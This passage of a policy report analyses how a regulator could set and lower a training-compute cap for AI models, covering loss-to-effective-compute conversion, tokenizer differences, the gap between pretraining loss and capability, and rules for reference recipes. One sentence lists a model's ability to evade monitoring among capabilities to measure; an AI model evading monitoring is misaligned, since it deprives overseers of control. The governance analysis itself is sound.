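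Measures of capability did not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a research note from 5 December in which METR hypothesizes that this difference arises because some models benefit more than others from producing longer outputs. For now, whether AI progress accelerated in early 2026 depends partly on whether one measures it by loss or task performance.

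### From loss to effective compute

OpenAI's record contains no FLOP, so nobody can calculate effective compute from it alone. The missing piece is a scaling curve for one fixed recipe, measured on the same code. If GPT-4's recipe is the reference and its reducible loss follows a power law with exponent a, then a model with loss L has

effective compute relative to GPT-4 = [(0.91 − E) / (L − E)]^(1/a)

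where E is the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code. Neither a nor E is public. The table calculates the result for the model with a loss of 0.76, using the two exponents from the earlier sections and three guesses for E. Both exponents come from web text, so the numbers illustrate the uncertainty and are not estimates of the true figure.

| Irreducible loss of the code | Exponent 0.154 (Chinchilla formula) | Exponent 0.093 (modern transformer) |
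|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 134 |
| 0.6 | 73 | 1,200 |

The same improvement in loss could thus represent three times GPT-4's effective compute or more than a thousand times, depending on the irreducible loss. The closer a model already is to the irreducible loss, the larger the share of the remaining reducible loss it has to remove to achieve that improvement. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki lists an "unknown floor" among four difficulties with his proposal.

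For the same reason, loss falling seven times as fast does not mean that effective compute is growing seven times as fast. With an exponent of 0.154 and an irreducible loss of 0.5, a year at the old rate, taking loss from 0.90 to 0.878, would correspond to a 1.4-fold increase in effective compute. A year at the new rate, taking loss from 0.88 to 0.724, would correspond to a 31-fold increase, or only 3.6-fold if the irreducible loss were zero.

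OpenAI could settle much of this by training a series of small models with GPT-4's recipe and publishing their losses on the same sample. It would also have to publish the training compute of its later models to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Davidson has asked AI companies for similar data, including how well new methods perform at the previous year's compute. He wants to forecast whether automated AI research could become self-reinforcing, but a regulator would need the same comparisons to calculate a cap.

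### Separate tests for each company

Anthropic responded to OpenAI on 4 December 2026 by publishing its own loss curve. Kaplan notes that each company tests its models on its own code, so a loss of 0.76 at one cannot be compared with a loss of 0.76 at the other. He does consider the slopes comparable.

The companies also divide text differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. That lowers the average loss per token without making the model better. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, but one company's tokenizer splits it into 30% more tokens. If the other company reports a loss of 0.76, this company reports

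0.76 / 1.3 = 0.58

which is already below the 0.68 to 0.70 at which Pachocki expects new capabilities. A common limit on loss per token would stop one company long before the other.

The slopes change by the same factor, so a fall of 0.156 a year in the first company's units would be 0.12 in the second's, even though both models had improved equally. A company that keeps its test and tokenizer can compare its own rate before and after February 2026, but comparing rates between companies requires a correction.

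OpenAI employees replied that the correction is not difficult. For example, the companies could divide the total loss on a file by its number of bytes instead of its number of tokens. Larsen and colleagues also think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset. A shared test would begin a new series, so the companies would have to run some of their old models on it to connect the two. This takes much less compute than retraining an old recipe, because they only need the stored models. But they should compare several models, because if the new text has a different irreducible loss, a single factor that links the two series correctly at a loss of 0.90 may be wrong at 0.70.

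### Equal loss and unequal capability

A good common test would still measure only pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores below o1 and o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model by this index. Kaplan found the same pattern in Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

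Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 gives a rough estimate of the gap. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower, and it scored ten points higher. If this relationship between loss and capability held, pretraining alone would have to lower the loss to about 0.86 to match o1 and about 0.84 to match o3. The estimate rests on only two models, which may also differ in their later training, but even a large error would leave a gap that the loss record does not show.

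The table implies that an effective-compute index meant to track capability needs a reference recipe that includes training after pretraining. Measured by pretraining loss alone, o1 has the same effective compute as GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reads the record as showing that even GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in pretraining. If so, a regulator that based a cap on pretraining loss would have recorded hardly any increase in effective compute between them.

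In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that the capability scores of open-weight models, which anyone can download, rise 52% as fast at constant loss as the best open-weight models improve overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar for code, web text and other kinds of test data. If it held for the leading companies, a fixed limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the result would hold, especially if a limit left companies no other way to improve their models.

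Kaplan also worries about that last possibility. He expects a limit on loss to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. He would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These would catch a model like o1, but none is measured in FLOP. To turn them into a compute cap, a regulator would have to find out how much training compute, including for reinforcement learning, current methods need to reach a given score.

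Larsen and colleagues support a limit on loss but worry that companies could keep discovering better methods without using them at full scale. If efficiency improved tenfold while the limit was in place, a company that abandoned it could immediately train with ten times the effective compute on the same number of operations. A recalibrated cap has the same weakness, because it lowers the permitted compute as methods improve but does not stop the improvement.

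In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose slowing AI research by limiting the share of compute that companies use to make AI more capable. Companies would disclose how they divide their compute, and independent auditors would check the figures. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. The limit needs no efficiency baseline because it compares current compute with current compute. But it only slows progress, so a company that kept to 15% could eventually train a model of any capability.

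## One training cap calculated on several bases

If a regulator sets a training cap of 10^24 FLOP and lowers it at a published rate of progress, the cap five years later could be between 10^19 and 10^24 FLOP, depending on the rate. The choice of reference recipe accounts for a factor of about 12 in that range. The rest comes from what each estimate counts, how researchers made it and which years it covers. A binding cap slows some of the progress that the index measures, so a rate measured while training runs were growing would make the cap too strict.

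### Five years at five published rates

The starting point of 10^24 FLOP is the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, although the draft does not lower it on a schedule. For this illustration, assume that 10^24 FLOP is the right cap in year 0 and that the regulator lowers it once a year without making new measurements. Assume also that the yearly efficiency gain g never changes and is the same for runs of every size. After t years the cap is

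C(t) = 10^24 / g^t

| Yearly gain | Source of the rate | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no growth) | Mixture-of-experts transformers against a dense transformer | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1.63 | The same transformers against an LSTM | 6.1 × 10^23 | 2.3 × 10^23 | 8.7 × 10^22 |
| 2.1 | Progress from 2012 to 2023 against an LSTM, from fitted curves | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^22 |
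| 2.83 | Progress from 2012 to 2023, from released models | 3.5 × 10^23 | 4.4 × 10^22 | 5.5 × 10^21 |
| 10 | Best guess in 2026 for all stages of training | 10^23 | 10^21 | 10^19 |

Only the difference between no growth and 63% growth a year is due entirely to the reference recipe, because Gundlach and colleagues calculated both rates for the same hypothetical series of models. In year 5, that difference makes one cap 11.5 times the other.

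The rate of 2.1 also has an LSTM as its base, but it includes the gains developers made by replacing the LSTM with the transformer and adopting the Chinchilla scaling rule. The 63% rate includes only the growing advantage of a transformer whose method stays the same. This difference lowers the year 5 cap by another factor of 3.5.

The rate of 2.83 comes from the eight-month doubling time in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. It covers the same years as the 2.1 rate, so the 4.4-fold difference between these caps comes mainly from method. The 2.1 estimate extends curves from small experiments, while the 2.83 estimate fits an equation to published results. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the gap could reflect better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations that they did not test, or errors in their own exponents. Part of the gap could also come from the base, because the study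 by Ho and colleagues has no fixed reference recipe.

The rates that give the most different caps in year 5 are 2.83 and the tenfold rate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose caps differ by a factor of about 550. The tenfold rate is a guess that covers more recent progress, includes post-training and concerns capability instead of loss. Its 80% interval of 2 to 50 would put the year-5 cap between 3.1 × 10^22 and 3.2 × 10^15 FLOP. A single H100 chip running at full speed, about 10^15 operations a second, would use up the lower budget in about three seconds. It is hard to believe that so little compute could soon do what takes 10^24 FLOP today. Even if efficiency improves 50-fold in some years, a regulator should not assume that it will do so for five years at one fixed level of capability.

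### How the cap affects its own index

The 63% rate is for an unchanged transformer whose training runs become 4.1 times larger every year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume. Under a binding cap, the largest legal runs could not grow that fast. Smaller developers could still expand their runs until they reached the cap, but the growth behind the 63% rate would largely stop.

The fitted curves from the earlier sections show the effect. The transformer's gain over the LSTM is proportional to C^0.388, where C is the transformer's training compute. The apparent rate of progress therefore depends on how the size of the runs changes:

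| Yearly change in the size of the runs | Apparent yearly progress against the LSTM |
|---|---|
| 4.1-fold growth | 73% |
| Twofold growth | 31% |
| No change | 0% |
| Reduction by a factor of 1.63 | −17% |

The current exponents give 73% for 4.1-fold growth, rather than the published 63%. A regulator that kept applying the 63% rate would be correcting for progress that the cap has stopped. The measured gain would fall as runs shrank, even though developers would still have all their old methods.

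If the regulator remeasures the gain each year, the new measurements partly correct the mistake. Suppose it lowers the cap to 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP in year 1 and then tests the transformer at that size. The gain over the LSTM is 17% lower than in year 0, so the formula K/G now permits 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The larger runs that follow have a larger gain, which lowers the next cap to 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP. After two more reviews, the cap is within about 1% of 10^24 FLOP, where it should have stayed. The swings would grow instead of dying out if the new recipe's exponent were more than twice that of the reference, which could happen with a much older or flatter reference curve.

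Introducing the cap can cause a similar error. Forethought puts the largest training runs at about 10^26 FLOP. The transformer's gain over the LSTM is about six times as large at 10^26 FLOP as at 10^24, according to the fitted curves. If the regulator calculated K from the gain in existing runs and then measured G in runs that obeyed the new cap, the formula would permit 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The regulator needs to know how fast efficiency would improve if compute stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of their estimated progress between 2012 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, both of which yield gains that depend on scale. The remaining improvements amount to a 2.6-fold gain in efficiency over eleven years, or about 9% a year. If progress continued only at that rate, the cap would have to fall to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP in five years.

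They conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Researchers would gain less from scale-dependent methods and might also overlook them, because a method that is very valuable in a large run can look unremarkable in a small one.

### Whether a fixed cap could last

In notes for Forethought in August 2026, J. Tillman used scale dependence to argue that a fixed cap would last longer than its supporters expect. The treaty's drafters themselves call restricting research into better algorithms "controversial and normally a bad idea", and MIRI's case for doing so depends partly on the estimate that efficiency improves threefold a year.

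Tillman replies that the threefold estimate comes from years when training runs were growing. If most of the gains came from scale-dependent methods, efficiency would improve more slowly at a constant budget. A fixed cap would then be more effective, and the case for banning research would be weaker.

In the projections for 2017 to 2025 given earlier, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months if training runs grew, but about every 13 months if they stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Over five years, the faster rate would lower a cap of 10^24 FLOP to 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP, and the slower rate would lower it to 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from replacing the LSTM with the transformer.

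The same reasoning counts against plans that let compute grow but try to hold back algorithmic progress. One such plan, *AI 2040*, would let training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035. Tillman expects larger runs to make good methods easier to discover. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a very poor version might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM at current scale, so researchers would be unlikely to overlook it for long.

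Better data is a serious problem for the argument about a fixed cap. Patel and Han measured a yearly gain of 57% at a constant 10^19 FLOP. At that rate, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 10^23 in five years. This is close to the 8.7 × 10^22 given by the 63% rate, but only by coincidence, because the 63% comes from enlarging the runs of an unchanged recipe, while the 57% comes from better recipes and data at a constant budget.

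Progress under a cap could also be slower than in their experiment. According to Patel and Han, model research mainly helped by making larger runs possible, for example by keeping training stable and fitting models into memory. That work would be worth less if runs could not grow. Most of the datasets in their experiment were also different selections from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and the gains from better selection are limited. However, they did not test synthetic data, which might allow further gains. They also cite researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could find many data improvements by trial and error.

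Existing large models offer another way around the limit. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of a larger model, BERT, and kept 97% of its capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. If developers could use the existing models exempted by MIRI's draft to teach new ones, a training run below the cap could benefit from compute used in a run above it.

Post-training can raise capability even when pretraining does not improve. Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At constant pretraining loss, their scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models. A regulator could not convert this result directly into a cap, because it holds loss constant instead of compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that is easier to convert.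 It equates the move to reasoning models with a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though these models cost much more to run. If a change of that size happened once in five years, on top of progress at 57% a year, the cap would have to fall to about 10^22 FLOP.

Tillman thinks the gains from reinforcement learning probably depend on scale too. A model has to succeed at a task sometimes before training can reinforce the successes, and small models may succeed too rarely. They also seem to stop improving at a lower level of performance. But nobody has measured how the gains change with compute, and Tillman acknowledges that the policy argument would be weaker if this guess were wrong.

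The number of useful methods still undiscovered is also uncertain. Tillman imagines separate pools of methods that become available at different amounts of compute. If so, past progress is weak evidence of the next pool's size. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would keep developers from methods that become available only at very large scales. But they would have years to search for methods in the pools already available, and many more researchers could afford to take part.

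*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) collected 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used. A quarter of them took negligible compute to develop. Limiting researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. All the experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, so a budget of 10^24 FLOP could repeat them about 25,000 times. Barnett's hypothetical limits apply to a researcher's total compute, whereas a cap on individual training runs allows any number of smaller experiments.

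A guest essay for Epoch AI reaches a different conclusion, that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Barnett counts every innovation equally and includes only the experiments in the paper that introduced it. The transformer took little compute to invent, but most of its advantage appeared in later, larger runs. Barnett also finds that the compute used for new innovations, excluding those that needed almost none, grew about 2.5-fold a year. If this continued, half of these innovations would need at least 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a limit at that level might begin to slow research. Scarce compute could also lead researchers to look for methods that work well in small runs, which would reduce the benefit of the cap.

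Recent evidence suggests that growth in compute does not explain all progress. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is a likelier explanation than scale-dependent methods. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week METR study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, though the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Nobody tested what would happen if training compute could not grow. Even so, a regulator should not assume that progress stops when training runs stop growing.

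Tillman's argument is a good reason not to apply the threefold rate automatically to a cap on pretraining loss. The argument is much weaker for a cap on capability, since better data and post-training could both raise capability without more compute.

### Changing the base in year three

Suppose the regulator has divided its cap by 1.63 each year on the LSTM base, and in year 3 replaces the LSTM with a dense transformer. On the new base, the mixture-of-experts models show no progress. The regulator can link the two series at their year 3 values, as statistical agencies do, or recalculate the whole history on the new base.

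| Year | LSTM base throughout | Linked in year 3 | Recalculated in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 6.1 × 10^23 | 6.1 × 10^23 | 6.1 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 3.8 × 10^23 | 3.8 × 10^23 | 3.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 2.3 × 10^23 | 2.3 × 10^23 | 10^24 |
| 4 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 2.3 × 10^23 | 10^24 |
| 5 | 8.7 × 10^22 | 2.3 × 10^23 | 10^24 |

Linking avoids a sudden change but permanently keeps the first three years of tightening. Recalculating removes that tightening, so the cap rises 4.3-fold at once. In this example the training method has not improved since year 0, so 10^24 is the correct cap and the linked cap is too strict.

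Linking works well when the old figures were right for their own period. Here they were wrong from year 1, because they applied to ever larger runs while the cap was supposed to hold performance constant. If the regulator had measured the gain at the target loss every year, the LSTM index would not have risen, and linking and recalculation would both have given 10^24. A large gap between the linked and recalculated figures is therefore a sign that someone measured at the wrong scale or made some other error.

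The recalculated cap can also be wrong. Suppose that better data and models have reduced the compute needed for the target by 57% a year, in the same sense, and that the comparison with the dense transformer leaves this out. The right cap would then be 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP in year 3 and 10^23 in year 5. The linked cap would be nearly right in year 3, by luck, but about twice the right cap in year 5. The recalculated cap would be almost four times the right cap in year 3 and nearly ten times in year 5. The regulator cannot tell from the two series alone which case applies, so it would have to train a model with current methods and see how much compute that takes.

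The cap also depends on the date of the change and the order of the recipes. If the regulator linked the series in year 1, the cap would stay at 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP; if it waited until year 5, the cap would stay at 8.7 × 10^22. A developer that wanted a loose cap would therefore press for an early replacement, and an opponent would try to delay it. Starting with the dense transformer and linking to the LSTM in year 3 would give a cap of 3.8 × 10^23 in year 5, compared with 2.3 × 10^23 for the opposite order.

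### Four rules for the base

A law could settle such disputes in advance by specifying when the regulator may replace the reference recipe, or by not using one. The table compares four possible rules for a cap at a fixed level of performance.

| Rule | Accuracy | Cost | Predictability | Room to favour a convenient base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent base | Poor with an LSTM, better with a recent transformer | Low once the reference curve exists | High for the base, lower for the cap | Large, but only at the start |
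| Scheduled replacement with an overlap | Good if the overlap is at the target | Moderate | High for the dates, lower for the cap | Some at each replacement |
| Replacement when the old recipe cannot reach the target | Poor at the moment of replacement | Low at first, then uncertain | Low | Large, because parties can dispute the trigger |
| Direct measurement at the target | Best | Moderate, with new training runs every year | High for the procedure, low for future caps | None for the base, some for the target |

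**Permanent base.** In theory a permanent base does no harm, since the reference recipe cancels out at a fixed loss, but measuring the recipe at that loss can be difficult. On the fitted curves, a modern transformer trained with 10^24 FLOP reaches a loss of about 2.41. The early transformer would need 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to match it, and the LSTM would need 1.9 × 10^28. At MIRI's rough price of a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, those runs would cost $2.5 million and $19 billion. A regulator could afford to check the early transformer's figure but would have to extrapolate the LSTM's from runs about eleven orders of magnitude smaller.

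A permanent base also puts all the political pressure on the initial choice. If the regulator planned to extrapolate a growth rate, developers would have a strong reason to argue for the dense transformer, because after five years the cap would be 11.5 times as high as with the LSTM. Once the base was chosen, nobody could switch to a more convenient one. The cap could still move unexpectedly if new experiments changed the estimated reference curve.

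Replacing the recipe on fixed dates prevents the parties from choosing a favourable moment, such as year 1 or year 5 in the example above. They could still argue over which recipe should come next. The law can make that choice less important by requiring both recipes to reach the target during the overlap, because the level of the cap stays the same whichever recipe is chosen. On the figures above, one full overlap between the early and modern transformers would cost about $3.5 million, plus tuning. An overlap at 10^22 FLOP would cost about $10,000 per run but would bring back the error from measuring at the wrong scale.

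A three-year schedule would require only one replacement in the example's five years, so errors in the links would have little time to accumulate. The new recipe would help mainly with the small, frequent tests between full reviews, because its curve would be closer to those of current methods.

**Replacement when the old recipe fails.** If the target is fixed, a recipe that can reach it in year 0 can still reach it in year 5, because neither the recipe nor the target has changed. This rule would replace the recipe only if the regulator chose a harder target, as Hernandez and Brown did when they replaced AlexNet, or discovered that it had misjudged the old recipe's curve.

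When the trigger applies, the regulator can no longer compare the two recipes at the target, because one of them cannot reach it. It would have to link them at an easier target, where the gain may be quite different. A party that preferred the old base could also claim that the old recipe would reach the original target with better tuning, and the regulator might find this hard to disprove.

**Direct measurement.** Each year the regulator could train models with the best available recipes at the current cap. If one exceeded the target, the regulator would repeat the run with less compute until the model just reached the target. That amount of compute would become the new cap. Runs of 10^24, 5 × 10^23 and 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP would cost less than $2 million in total, excluding tuning. The tests would become cheaper as the cap fell.

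Pachocki's proposed limits on perplexity also apply to performance itself. Under the rule described here, however, developers would receive a limit in FLOP and would know before training whether they could comply. They would not know the cap several years ahead. The regulator could give them a year's notice, but if efficiency improved tenfold in that year, the cap would be ten times too high by the end of it. Unpublished methods could also make it too high from the start.

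This rule would have no base, so no one could gain from choosing a convenient one. The parties would argue about the target instead. A company unusually good at reinforcement learning would benefit from a target in pretraining loss, which leaves that stage out. If the target were a capability score, the regulator would have to include reinforcement learning in its own test runs and count the compute, which would make each review slower and more expensive.
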